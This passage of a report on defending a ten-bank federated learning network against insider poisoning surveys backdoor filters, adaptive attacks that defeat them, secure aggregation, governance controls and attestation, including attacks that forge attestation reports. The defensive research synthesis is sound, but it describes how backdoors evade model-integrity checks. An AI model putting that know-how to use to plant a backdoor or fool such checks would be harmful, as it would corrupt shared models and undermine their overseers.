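*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) reports one of the few comparisons of defences in a network the size of our ten banks. All ten members took part in every round and trained an image classifier. The paper's default is 10% malicious members, so one of the ten was an attacker. The attacker wanted the model to misclassify any picture containing a certain pattern of pixels.

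Their defence, FeRA, relies on the observation that a member planting a backdoor trains its model to respond reliably to one feature, which tends to make the model's internal responses vary less than an honest member's. The coordinator feeds 64 reference images to each member's model and records the responses just before the final layer. One filter flags a member when its responses vary little, its model points away from the shared one, and its model closely resembles another member's. A second filter flags members whose responses have changed far more than is typical.

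FeRA reduces flagged members' updates to a tenth rather than excluding them. This matters because the first filter is broad. It flags members who are in the lower half on each of the first two measures and in the top 40% on the third. If the measures were unrelated, about one honest member in ten would meet all three conditions by chance.

The table gives ordinary accuracy first and the backdoor's success rate second.

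| Defence | How it works | Members with similar data | Members with uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain averaging | 88.4% / 92.8% | 85.7% / 91.5% |
| FoolsGold | Gives less weight to members that resemble each other | 88.3% / 69.2% | 85.7% / 20.3% |
| FLAME | Drops unusual directions, clips and adds noise | 83.9% / 18.7% | 81.3% / 22.5% |
| FLTrust | Compares updates with clean data | 85.2% / 14.4% | 82.8% / 18.0% |
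| Lockdown | Confines each member's training to part of the model | 88.1% / 6.4% | 81.4% / 10.8% |
| RLR | Reverses changes on which too few members agree | 79.3% / 2.4% | 59.9% / 3.4% |
| FeRA | Checks internal responses | 88.3% / 0.9% | 85.7% / 1.9% |

RLR stopped the backdoor almost as well as FeRA, but it lowered the model's accuracy by 26 points when the data was uneven. FoolsGold looks for groups of attackers who behave alike, so it is poorly suited to detecting a lone attacker.

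The comparison of ten members did not include Krum, but Multi-Krum did badly in a test with 100 members. Six backdoors succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 93% without a defence, and accuracy dropped from 88% to 77%. Without an attack, Multi-Krum lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points. On a harder set of photographs, a backdoor worked slightly more often with Multi-Krum than without any defence. When a rule selects only a few updates, a malicious one that gets through has more weight than it would in a plain average.

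FeRA looks promising for networks between organisations, but the evidence is still narrow. These tests used images, and the paper assumes that fewer than half of the members are malicious. In the larger network, one backdoor succeeded 19% of the time when members' data differed very strongly, compared with 1% when their data was similar. The reference images do not have to match the members' data closely. With 64 images from a different collection, a backdoor succeeded only 3.6% of the time.

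### Attackers who know the filter

Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated many single defences. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against 13 defences and tested seven of them in a network of 20 members. They assumed the worst case, an attacker who knows the defence's rule and settings and every honest update of the current round. A bank would normally know much less, although an insider at the coordinator might know all of it.

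| Defence | Malicious members needed, out of 20 | Backdoor success | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 1 | 90% | 88% |
| Krum | 1 | 97% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 1 | 87% | 79% |
| FLAME | 2 | 56% | 82% |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 99.8% | 83% |
| Multi-Metrics, which scores updates by several distances | 4 | 99% | 76% |

The seventh defence, a repeated version of the median of group averages, also failed with two malicious members.

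Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures by the distance $\delta$ between a malicious update and the honest average. Filters such as Krum catch updates beyond some distance $\delta_1$, but have to let closer ones through or the model could not learn. Fine-tuning the combined model on clean data removes weak backdoors, below some $\delta_2$, but cannot remove strong ones without damaging the model. Used together, the two defences miss only backdoors between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$, and miss none if $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$.

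The researchers combined each filter with a form of fine-tuning that limits how far the model can change in one step. The coordinator did the fine-tuning with 2,000 clean images, fewer than the average member held. Three of the combinations withstood eight malicious members out of 20, the highest number tested.

| Filter combined with fine-tuning | Backdoor success with eight attackers | Ordinary accuracy |
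|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics | 36% | 80% |

Not every combination worked. Norm clipping with fine-tuning failed against four attackers, and the median of group averages with fine-tuning failed against two.

Fenaux and colleagues describe the three best combinations as undefeated, but they count a backdoor as stopped if it works less than half the time. A backdoor that gets fraudulent payments through 36% of the time might still be useful to a criminal. The combinations also lost 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy compared with an undefended model, which reached about 85%. They are still a large improvement on Krum alone, which let the backdoor succeed 97% of the time with a single attacker.

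Raj and colleagues also recommend carefully chosen combinations of defences over any single one. FeRA's results support this. When an attack deliberately imitated normal variation, the backdoor succeeded 96% of the time against FeRA's first filter alone, but 2% of the time when the second was added.

For a fraud model, fine-tuning has the same weakness as FLTrust, because the coordinator may have no examples of a rare fraud.

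### Checking updates the coordinator cannot see

Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that all these filters need. If ten masked updates add up to −10, the coordinator can't tell whether nine banks sent +1 and one sent −19, or all ten sent −1. Each bank could clip its own update before masking it, but a malicious bank would skip this step.

Researchers have proposed several ways to check updates without revealing them.

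| Approach | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Each bank proves that its update is within the limit without showing it | A short update can still contain a backdoor |
| Hidden distances | The parties compute how far apart the updates are, but not the updates themselves | The calculation is complicated, and the filter's limits still apply |
| Homomorphic encryption | The server compares encrypted updates | It is slow, and someone has to manage the keys |
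| Multi-party computation | Several servers each hold a meaningless part of every update and run the filter together | It requires much more communication, and the servers must not collude |
| Secure enclave | A protected part of a processor decrypts and checks the updates | The banks have to trust the chip maker, and attackers may find ways to observe the processor |

Clipping is the easiest filter to combine with secure aggregation. Fenaux and colleagues note that zero-knowledge proofs can enforce it efficiently, but in their tests a single attacker defeated clipping.

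Krum is also a good candidate because it requires only the distances between updates, and ten banks have just 45 pairs to compare. *ByzSecAgg* (2023) combines Krum with secure aggregation in this way. It keeps Krum's condition that tolerating $f$ bad members takes more than $2f+2$ members in total, so ten banks could still tolerate at most three.

Other comparisons work on encrypted updates. Raj and colleagues describe a scheme that measures the angles between them and withstands up to 50% malicious members. FeRA needs each member's complete model to measure the model's responses, so Obioma and colleagues suggest running that step in a secure enclave, though their implementation does not require one.

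The banks could also do without secure aggregation and let the coordinator see their updates. This is more realistic for ten organisations with contracts and a coordinator they already trust than for millions of phone users. But a dishonest coordinator could then try to reconstruct customers' data from the updates. Unless the banks are willing to use one of the more complicated schemes, they have to decide whether they worry more about a prying coordinator or a malicious member.

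### What the software offers

In the comparison of 14 platforms by Chen and colleagues, the three with robust aggregation all list Krum:

| Platform | Developed by | Robust rules listed | Secure aggregation listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM FL | IBM | Krum | Yes |
| FedScope | Alibaba | Krum, Bulyan and others | No |
| Flower | Researchers at Cambridge | Krum, Bulyan | Yes |

Bulyan repeatedly applies a rule such as Krum to select updates, then takes their trimmed mean. None of the 14 platforms in the comparison lists FLTrust, but the comparison does not cover NVIDIA FLARE.

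IBM FL and Flower each list Krum and secure aggregation, but a network can't necessarily use the two together. Ordinary Krum needs the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides, so the software would also need a way to compute the distances between updates without revealing them.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low adoption to the complexity of the defences and the computation and extra infrastructure they need. Computation should matter less to ten banks than to a network of phones, since ten updates are quick to compare. Setting up the defences is probably harder. A coordinator that uses Krum has to decide in advance how many banks might be malicious, and one that uses FLTrust has to find clean examples of fraud that the banks may not share.

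## Admission, roles and contracts

A filter can act only after someone has sent a harmful update. The ten banks can also agree on who can send updates, what each person may do, and what happens to a bank that breaks the rules. Networks between organisations already rely heavily on such agreements, although there is little evidence of how well they stop insiders.

### What networks do now

Kuo and colleagues held 21 interviews from May to September 2025, and every project they heard about relied on legal contracts. The contracts covered the training procedure, the data each member should supply, the use of the finished model and the penalties for breaking the agreement. Each deployment had a single trusted coordinator, which also admitted members and arranged their contracts.

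Kuo and colleagues point out that a contract gives members a legal way to retaliate and enough trust to start working together, but adds no defence against an attack. The threat of a lawsuit may deter a bank's managers, but a harmful update would still reach the server. Members may take further precautions that the interviews missed, since only four of the 21 interviewees worked for member organisations.

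*Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network* (Chomutare, Babic and colleagues, 2024) describes six sites in five countries that adopted a common code of conduct. The code makes each participant responsible for the accuracy of its data and refers disputes to a procedure in the consortium agreement. The members are joint controllers under data protection law, meaning they decide together why and how to process the data. These duties would help the other members hold a careless hospital to account, but only after discovering that its data were wrong. So far the network has trained only on public data.

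Researchers have written less about who takes part. In *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*, Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier review of 89 federated learning methods for healthcare, 87 of which did not authenticate the participating sites. Many of the researchers who developed those methods probably left authentication to the software a real network would use.

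### A risk matrix for medical centres

McWeeney proposes a more systematic approach for university hospitals. The hospital's AI governance committee and chief information security officer start by rating the risk of the project's data and model. Identifiable patient records, genomes and data on rare conditions are high risk, while synthetic or aggregated data are low risk. A model is high risk if it is complex, like a large language model, or directly affects patients' care. Decision trees and linear models for research or administration are low risk.

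The two ratings determine how much scrutiny the project gets. Every project follows the principle of least privilege, which gives people only the access their job requires.

| Data risk | Model risk | Governance review covers | Security review adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetting of the Project Admin and Org Admins; encrypted updates, random noise or both |
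| High | Low | Memorisation, resistance to attack | Vetting of the Project Admin and Org Admins |
| Low | High | Suitability, performance across sites, fairness, resistance to attack | Extra scrutiny of Leads and Org Admins |
| Low | Low | A shortened review | Nothing further |

The reviewers also collect a record of each person's qualifications for their role, the file that sets out people's rights, the privacy settings, and the configuration of the server and sites. For the model, they collect test results and a model card, which describes its intended use and limits. If something goes wrong, an investigator can compare what people did with what they had permission to do.

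In one of McWeeney's examples, several medical centres train a model made of many small decision trees on de-identified records, for research only. Both risks are low, so the project gets a shortened review. If the centres add genomic data, the data may become high risk. The committee then wants evidence that the model does not memorise patients' data and can resist attacks, and the security office checks who holds each role.

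Adding the genomes barely changes the risk of poisoning. A dishonest Project Admin could have altered the model just as easily before they were added, when the matrix did not call for vetting. The matrix also does not single out the Project Admin when a high-risk model is trained on low-risk data, even though that person manages the server. It is better suited to protecting patients' records than to protecting the model. A network concerned about poisoning should vet the Project Admin regardless of the data.

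The ten banks' fraud model would probably rate high on both counts, since it uses customers' records and blocks payments as they happen. The banks would then have to encrypt their updates, add noise or do both. They might prefer noise, because most of the coordinator's filters would not work on encrypted updates.

McWeeney and co-authors based the framework on existing standards and the first year of a prototype network for US cancer centres. They describe it as illustrative, not validated. They report no test of whether two committees would give the same project the same rating, or whether the vetting would catch a dishonest administrator. They also haven't tried it outside medical centres.

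### What each control does to an insider

Most of the controls that a network can write into its rules work against some insiders and not others.

| Control | Whom it hinders | Who can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks at admission | A worker with a stolen identity, or a bank that does not exist | An employee who takes a bribe years later |
| Two-person approval | A Lead who wants to send harmful code to every bank | Two accomplices, or a Lead whose colleague approves without reading |
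| Separation of duties | An Org Admin who would otherwise write, approve and run the same code | A specialist whose work nobody else understands |
| Access expiry | A former employee, or a thief with an old password | Anyone who needs only one round |
| Minimum security standards | An outsider who breaks in through a careless bank | An employee with legitimate access |
| Audit rights | A bank whose managers tell staff to falsify labels | A bank that falsifies only a few |
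| Notification duties | A bank that would rather keep a break-in quiet | An intruder whom the bank has not noticed |
| Liability | Managers who expect to profit from cheating | A worker whom nobody can identify or sue |
| Expulsion | A bank that the others have caught | A bank whose backdoor is already in the model |

Identity checks have to cover organisations as well as people. If a dishonest Project Admin enrolled an invented eleventh bank to help one malicious bank, the two would contribute 18% of an equal-weight average instead of 10%. The other banks could prevent this by comparing the list of certificates with the signed contracts. For employees, the North Korean cases suggest that checking documents remotely is not enough for jobs such as Lead or data engineer.

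*Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) describes a demonstration in which permission to train became active only after two hospitals had approved it. Each later request had to carry a signed permission with an expiry date, along with proof that the sender held a matching secret key. The software refused a request that had been altered to cover a different group of patients. The demonstration used pictures of handwritten digits in place of medical scans, so it tested the permissions but not a real medical project.

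Joint approval is strongest when the two approvers have little in common. If each independently has a 1% chance of being dishonest, the chance that both are dishonest is one in 10,000. That estimate is unreliable if one of them recommended the other for the job. A network could require the second approver to come from another bank, which would also make it harder for one bank's managers to force a change through.

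Separation of duties can make label flipping easier to catch. If a data engineer mislabels cases in the training data and a colleague independently prepares the test data from the original records, the model will fail on those cases. At the coordinator, the person who runs the server should not also be able to exempt a bank from the filter.

Expiry dates limit how long a thief can use a stolen certificate. FLARE's certificates last up to 360 days. A thief who steals a 360-day certificate at a random moment can use it for 180 days on average, compared with 15 days for a 30-day certificate. Shorter lifetimes help against attacks that need many rounds, but model replacement can succeed in one. The network therefore also needs a way to cancel a permission immediately, which Fenoglio and Treleaven leave to future work.

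Minimum security standards might require two-step logins and prompt software updates. If they halved each bank's illustrative 2% yearly risk of compromise, the risk that at least one of the ten was compromised would fall from 18% to about 10%. But a standard that required every bank to buy the same security product would give them another shared supplier.

Audit rights are the only control in the table that lets an outsider look for false labels directly. The auditor could work at the bank under a duty of confidentiality, so no records would have to leave. If a bank has mislabelled 600 of its 10,000 fraud cases, an auditor who checks 50 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the bank mislabelled only 60, the chance is 26%, and a single false label would look like an ordinary mistake. Checking a separate sample from each type of fraud would help, because an attacker is likely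 to concentrate on one type.

If the contract requires banks to report break-ins, lost credentials and suspicious dismissals, the coordinator can suspend a bank's updates while someone investigates. Banks may be reluctant to tell competitors about such problems, so the contract could let them report only to the coordinator and set lower penalties for those that report early.

Liability deters a bank only if the others can prove what it did. If cheating brings a gain of $G$, the penalty is $P$ and the chance of proof is $q$, a bank that cares only about money will cheat unless

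$$qP>G$$

A penalty of five times the attacker's gain deters an attack only if the chance of proving it exceeds 20%. Backdoors may be hard to prove that often, especially if secure aggregation hides who sent which update.

Expelling a bank stops its future updates but leaves the effects of its past ones in the model. Expulsion would hurt a bank that depends on the network more than one that has already got what it wanted. The contract should also require more evidence than an unusual update before the network expels a bank, because an honest bank that has seen a rare fraud may send one.

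### Rules that software enforces

A contract may end on 30 June, but a bank's machine will keep sending updates on 1 July unless someone disconnects it. FLA³, the platform that Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues built for hospitals, checks such rules automatically. It allows site $n$ to take action $a$ in study $s$ at time $t$ only if

$$t<T_s\quad\text{and}\quad n\in M_s\quad\text{and}\quad t<T_{n,s}\quad\text{and}\quad a\in R_n$$

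Here $T_s$ is the date when the study's approval ends, $M_s$ is the list of its members, $T_{n,s}$ is the date when the site's own membership ends, and $R_n$ contains the actions that the site's role permits. The server checks these conditions when a site connects, when it joins a study and again before every aggregation. If any information is missing, the server refuses the request. FLARE, by contrast, allows a request when a site's own additional check gives no answer.

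The researchers ran 47 tests, and in 19 of them they tried to confuse the software with missing, duplicate or malformed information. All 47 gave the expected result. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but they don't check whether those rules correctly reflect the relevant laws and contracts. People still have to translate these into rules by hand, and the researchers acknowledge that they may make mistakes.

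They also installed the platform at five institutions in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia. The study simulated training with data from 25 English blood donation centres. The resulting model was as accurate as one trained on pooled data, as expected, because the checks control who takes part and do not change the calculations. The paper gives no figures for the time or money the checks require.

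A second paper, *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction* (Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues, 2026), describes real training on FLA³ between a hospital in Amsterdam and England's blood donation service. If either site tries to send an update outside its allotted time, the software blocks the update before it leaves and records the rule and the time in a signed log. Access rules matter a great deal in such a small network, because the median and similar filters need an honest majority, and there is none if one of the two members is bad.

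FLA³ would stop a suspended bank, or one allowed only to observe, from changing the model, but Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues make clear that it would not stop a current member from sending a poisoned update. The software that decides access runs on the central server, so a dishonest operator there could presumably bypass it.

### What the checks cost

S. Janardhan and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of automatic checks in *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems*. They simulated ten members that trained a small model to predict income from census records. Each member reported how fair and consistent its model was, and the coordinator recalculated these figures on its own data. The coordinator could then accept the member's update, reduce its weight or exclude it.

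| Method | Share of malicious updaters caught | Share of members with false reports caught | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0% | 0% | 3.82 ms |
| Checks that trust members' reports | 100% | 0% | 4.45 ms |
| Checks that recalculate the reports | 100% | 100% | 173.67 ms |

The full checks took 45 times as long as plain averaging, but added only about four seconds over the 25-round run. A larger model would take longer to check, but computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for ten banks.

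The coordinator's treatment of honest members is a bigger problem. In the final rounds of five runs where honest members' data differed, it excluded 15 of their 50 updates and reduced the weight of another 26 for missing a strict fairness target, so at most nine kept their full influence. The benefit of the checks was also unclear because the simulated attack hardly harmed the model. Accuracy was 84.0% with the checks and 84.1% without them.

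Members can instead prove that they followed a rule without showing their data. In *PoCoFL* (George, Mishra and Abidin, 2026), each member first makes a cryptographic commitment to its dataset, which fixes the contents without revealing them. It then proves that its new model performs well enough on that dataset and that it has reported the dataset's true size, so a bank with 200,000 transactions could no longer simply claim to have ten million.

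A participant could still add invented records before sealing the envelope. One that flips labels would also pass, because its model fits its own false labels. George and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not show the data are genuine.

Their system also makes the coordinator prove that it combined the recorded updates by the agreed rule. This would stop a dishonest operator from writing an arbitrary model, but the operator could still leave a bank's update out of the record.

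On a powerful server, a member needed between 80 and 640 seconds, depending on the rule, to produce each proof, which covered at most four small images. Checking a proof took less than four seconds. A bank could not yet practically prove anything about 200,000 transactions this way, though it might do so for a small sample. Proving that an encrypted update stayed within a size limit was much faster, taking about 2.5 seconds, but attackers can defeat such limits.

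### What the general standards ask for

Organisations can start from two general standards. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards institute NIST, is voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, binds only those that adopt it or commit to it by contract. The table combines NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) with a comparison that NIST published, based on the final draft of the ISO standard. The last column applies both standards to the banks.

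| What NIST's framework asks for | Matching topic in ISO/IEC 42001 | Example for the ten banks |
|---|---|---|
| Documented roles and lines of communication | Roles, responsibilities and authorities | A list of who labels data, approves code and runs the server |
| Risk training for staff and partners | Competence | Approvers who can understand the code in front of them |
| Policies for risks from third parties | Allocating responsibilities; suppliers | An agreement on who answers for a tampered library |
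| Plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or AI systems | Allocating responsibilities; suppliers | A way to keep blocking fraud if the shared model fails |
| Ways to identify incidents and share information | Communication of incidents | A duty to report stolen credentials |
| Monitoring of the system in use | Recording of event logs | Matching logs at the server and each bank |
| Assessment by people who did not build the system | Internal audit programme | A yearly check of labels and access rights |

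Neither standard deals with the main difficulty of a federated network, which is that ten organisations must trust each other's work but each can inspect only its own. A bank could satisfy every row of the table and still send false labels. Janardhan and colleagues note that neither standard specifies what to check in each round of training. McWeeney adds that the standards don't fully cover how partner institutions share accountability or how to handle a particular platform's roles.

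The banks could use their contract to fill some of these gaps, for example by stating who may suspend a member and on what evidence. NIST is revising its framework, so its details may change. Some networks will also face binding rules. George and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs and resist data and model poisoning. Those requirements take effect in December 2027, or August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

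### Whether small members can afford it

It is expensive to assign each role to a different person, run regular audits and employ staff who can read training code. In the Nordic-Baltic network, every site needed someone who thoroughly understood the code of each job that ran there, and the consortium could not always find the right people. Chomutare and colleagues write that the consortium's funding was "not nearly enough", and they expect smaller institutions to struggle most.

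Strict rules could therefore push out the members that need the network most. Kuo and colleagues found that organisations with the least data tend to gain the most from a shared model, and that networks already form mainly among organisations of similar size.

Suppose the cost drives four small banks out of the network of ten. With the same 2% yearly risk for each bank, the chance that at least one is compromised falls from 18% to 11%. However, Krum tolerates three bad members among ten but only one among six. The remaining banks would also lose what the other four knew about frauds in their regions.

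Small banks could save money by sharing a code reviewer or an administrator, but one dishonest person could then let harmful code into several banks. They could also join as observers, a role in FLA³ that allows a site to test the model but not to train it. An observer cannot poison the model and needs fewer controls, but the model cannot learn from that bank's fraud cases.

It seems more sensible to match the requirements to the damage a person or bank could do than to impose all of them on everyone. The coordinator's operator and the Lead can affect all ten banks, so strict vetting and joint approval are worth the effort for them. A labeller who handles a small share of one bank's cases needs little more than to have a colleague check a sample of their work.

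### How much power the coordinator should have

Most of these controls depend on the coordinator, so a dishonest insider at the coordinator could undermine them. Kuo and colleagues also warn that the coordinator may become a single point of failure. One interviewee at a financial firm doubted that people would want to trust a single party in the long run.

Power can also be concentrated in a small group of members. An interviewee from a platform company described an "inner circle" of experienced organisations that lead a network, while the others are happy to take part because they benefit. A small bank outside the inner circle may have little say in whom the network admits.

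*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) warns that a coordinator could change the rules after seeing the results, for instance by relaxing the limit on update size just before an accomplice attacks. The paper proposes a delay of at least five rounds before any change takes effect, so a change proposed in round 95 could not apply before round 100. A permanent shared record would show which rules applied in each round.

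The delay would give honest banks time to object to a looser rule. Delaying suspensions too would be dangerous, because someone with stolen credentials could keep attacking for five rounds. The banks could let the coordinator suspend a member at once but make it wait before relaxing a rule or readmitting anyone.

One advantage of a central coordinator is that the banks can vet and audit one small team more easily than ten. The arrangement is reasonable as long as someone else also checks the coordinator's work. The banks could keep their own logs, approve new members jointly and hire an auditor who reports to all of them.

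### Where each organisation's control ends

A bank can vet its own staff but not those of the other nine. The contract can require every bank to vet its employees, and an auditor can check that each one did, but each bank still has to rely on the others' judgement about whom to trust.

Fenoglio and Treleaven describe further problems with applying rules across organisations. Each organisation translates the rules into its own software, and over time the translations diverge and accumulate exceptions. An auditor who asks why someone had permission to do something may have to reconstruct the answer from old settings and incomplete logs. Members may also assume that permission to train a model includes permission to use or export whatever it produces.

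Signed permissions reduce these problems because each request carries the same rule, which every site can check without asking a central server. But the permissions show only that a request is authorised. A bribed Lead with a valid permission would pass the check, and Fenoglio and Treleaven exclude model integrity from what their system protects.

The banks' rules are even harder to apply to suppliers. The banks can require a staffing company to verify its workers' identities, or a data vendor to accept liability for false labels. But these rules would not cover open-source volunteers such as Jia Tan, who tampered with XZ Utils.

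## Checking the code, tracing an attack and undoing it

Suppose the Lead at the third bank has written a new training program and wants all ten banks to run it. The contract specifies who may approve the program, but the approvers still have to find out what it does and confirm that each bank runs the version they approved. If the banks discover months later that the shared model is poisoned, they have to work out where the poison came from and how to remove it.

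### Before the program runs

The program depends on a framework, many libraries and perhaps a pretrained model, so reading the Lead's own code covers only part of what will run. Ordinary software controls can protect the other parts.

| Control | How it works | Supplied part it protects | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Someone other than the author reads the program first | Training code | Harmful code that the reviewer does not recognise |
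| Signed packages | Each bank checks the publisher's digital signature before installing | Framework, libraries, starting model | Harmful code from someone with the right to sign |
| Pinned dependencies | A file fixes the exact version and fingerprint of every library | Libraries | A library that was already harmful when the banks pinned it |
| Software bill of materials | The supplier lists every component in a release | Framework, libraries | Flaws that nobody has reported |
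| Safe message format | Messages and model files can hold data but not instructions | Framework, starting model | A backdoor in the model's numbers |
| Sandbox | The program can reach the training data and the server, but nothing else at the bank | The bank's other systems, if the code or a library is harmful | A poisoned update |
| Prompt patching | The banks install security fixes soon after their release | Framework, libraries, drivers, firmware | A tampered release that looks like a fix |

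A bank that had pinned an earlier release of the Microsoft agent package would not have installed the malicious releases automatically. Comparing the XZ Utils release with the project's public source code might have stopped Jia Tan, because a script that activated the hidden code was only in the release. Checking signatures would not have helped, since Jia Tan had the right to publish releases.

A bill of materials saves time when someone reports a flaw in a library that nobody at the bank chose, although it does not block anything. The ten banks could also compare their lists to see which components they all share, and therefore which supplier could compromise a majority of them at once.

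Pinning a library delays security fixes, since the library keeps its flaws until someone changes the file. If a release fixes a flaw that outsiders can exploit, one bank could test it on an isolated machine and the rest could then install it within days. The banks could wait a few weeks before installing routine releases, in case someone finds tampering.

Code review is probably the least reliable of these controls. Only one of the 30 students in the test by Kim and colleagues found the malicious code, and the automated audits by Li and colleagues also failed. Reviewers are more likely to catch malicious code if they have less to read, so a network could approve one training program thoroughly and let Leads change only its settings. Similarly, FLARE's mode for protected hardware blocks jobs that include their own code, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing*, so the third bank's Lead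 would have to get the new program into the approved software first.

A sandbox is better at preventing theft than poisoning. It can stop harmful code from reading the bank's other files or contacting an outside server. But the program has to send an update, which can contain a backdoor or, as in the attack by Gong and colleagues, stolen records.

### How attestation works

Even after a careful review, an administrator at one bank could run a different program from the one reviewed. Attestation lets someone elsewhere verify which software a machine is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of the machine that the processor isolates. The processor also encrypts the area's memory, so even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change what is inside.

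For the Lead's new program, the check would have six steps:

1. The approvers build the program with its libraries and record the fingerprint of the result. In *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), which describes a system for collecting statistics from users' devices, the operator makes the code and its fingerprint available for audit.
2. A bank loads the program into the protected area, and the processor calculates the fingerprint of what it has loaded.
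3. The coordinator sends the bank a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor produces a report. It typically contains the fingerprint, some further data and a signature made with a key that the chip maker endorses, according to *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025). Including the random number shows that the report is new.
5. The coordinator checks the signature and the random number, and compares the fingerprint with the approved one.
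6. If everything matches, the coordinator sends the current model over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

The banks can check the server in the same way. This may be the more valuable use, because the server's operator could otherwise write any numbers into the model. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) describes phones that compare the server's report with a list of approved fingerprints and keep a record that the user can verify later. Collecting these records from one phone at a time is slow, so the paper also proposes a public log. Ten banks could exchange their records instead.

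In FLARE, a bank and the server verify each other when the bank joins, and all sites repeat the checks at regular intervals. If a check fails, the whole system shuts down. This keeps the model away from an unverified machine, but it also lets one bank halt training for the other nine, whether through a fault or on purpose. FLARE doesn't check sites that lack the necessary hardware, so an attacker might choose a bank with ordinary servers.

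### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation can prevent a bank from training honestly and then sending −19, but only if the report also covers the update. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, designed a system called Sentinel that does this. In each round, member $k$'s protected recorder produces the signature

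$$\sigma_k=\operatorname{Sign}\bigl(H(F_k,V_k,\Delta_k,c_k)\bigr)$$

Here $H$ calculates a fingerprint, $F_k$ records the order in which the program's steps ran, and $V_k$ records how it used important values such as the training data and the learning rate. $\Delta_k$ is the update and $c_k$ is the random number for that round. The signature no longer matches if someone changes the update afterwards, and the random number is wrong if a member resends an old report. The researchers tested a prototype on Raspberry Pi computers and reported that it needed little extra time or memory.

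Checking that each member runs an approved program would rule out several of the strongest attacks. Model replacement and the "dictator" attack both require a member to alter its update, which an approved program would not do. The attacker would have to rely on false data, which failed on its own in the test with mislabelled sandals.

But false labels can be enough if one bank holds most cases of a rare fraud. Sentinel makes the dataset read-only before training starts, which stops an intruder from changing it during the run. It cannot detect whether an employee mislabelled a case the month before. If one did, the signature would show only that the bank ran the training correctly, not that the labels were accurate.

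Attestation also cannot show that approved code is harmless. If reviewers miss a backdoor in the Lead's program, valid reports from all ten banks show only that they are running that program. NVIDIA's *FLARE Confidential Federated AI* lists backdoors and malicious updates in the protected application among the remaining risks. It also warns that the check has to cover everything from the hardware to the application. Otherwise, someone could change the training program before launch without the change showing up in the report.

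### When the attacker runs the machine

Cloud customers use trusted execution environments so that they don't have to trust the company that runs the server. In a federated network, the bank under suspicion may run the server itself. An insider there could control the system software and firmware, and might also have physical access to the machine.

Recent attacks show that this much access can be enough. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports two attacks that someone who controls a server can carry out on its AMD processor. Both exposed protected data, and Mior could also change the data and forge attestation reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary, describes the Mior attack as software-only. AMD released a first fix for Mior in August and planned to give server makers another in December.

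Physical access to a server allows further attacks. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, forged attestation reports on Intel's system after brief access to a server, using a device built from $159 of parts. They say an attacker could get that access as a data-centre insider or by tampering with the server during delivery. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted the keys used to authenticate attestation reports from fully updated Intel machines, with equipment costing less than $1,000. Their attack also exposed protected data on AMD processors. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no fix for it, because AMD does not design this protection to withstand physical attacks.

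Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting reports only from processors known to be in secure places. With ten banks, an auditor could visit each training server and register its processor. This would expose an intruder who used a machine elsewhere, but a server inside a bank is not secure against that bank's own administrators. Moving the server to an outside data centre would help, though the banks would then have to trust the data centre's staff.

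An attestation report can also be genuine but come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden. An attacker could let a user verify an approved server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers examined seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

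All of these checks depend on the chip maker, because a dishonest maker, or a thief with its signing keys, could vouch for any software. HL7 Europe notes that European hospitals cannot always assume the maker is trustworthy, since most chip makers are based outside Europe. FLARE's set-up for an organisation's own servers depends on two makers, AMD for the main processors and NVIDIA for the graphics processors. Both types of processor handle the training, so a flaw in either could expose it.

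Attestation is therefore most useful against outsiders and employees with limited access. It gives weaker protection against a determined administrator, and weaker still against a bank whose managers want to cheat.

### Testing each new model at several banks

The banks can also check the model itself for harm. Each bank tests every new version, one type of fraud at a time, on labelled cases it kept out of training. It tells the other banks whether the model passed, but the cases never leave the bank. If the model usually catches 18 of a bank's 20 test cases of one fraud and a new version catches only 8, the bank has good reason to object.

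False alarms are a problem when many banks run many tests. If each bank has a 1% chance of a false alarm per round, the chance that at least one of the ten banks raises one over 50 rounds is 99%. If the network stops only when two banks object in the same round, the chance falls to 19%. But the network would then ignore a real warning about a fraud that only one bank has seen. A single objection should therefore start an investigation, even if training continues in the meantime.

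Tools that search a finished model for backdoors may not be an adequate substitute. Lu and colleagues tested one such tool, Neural Cleanse, on federated image classifiers. It missed a backdoor they had planted, wrongly flagged a class in a clean model, and gave different results when they repeated the test.

### A misconduct detector for healthcare networks

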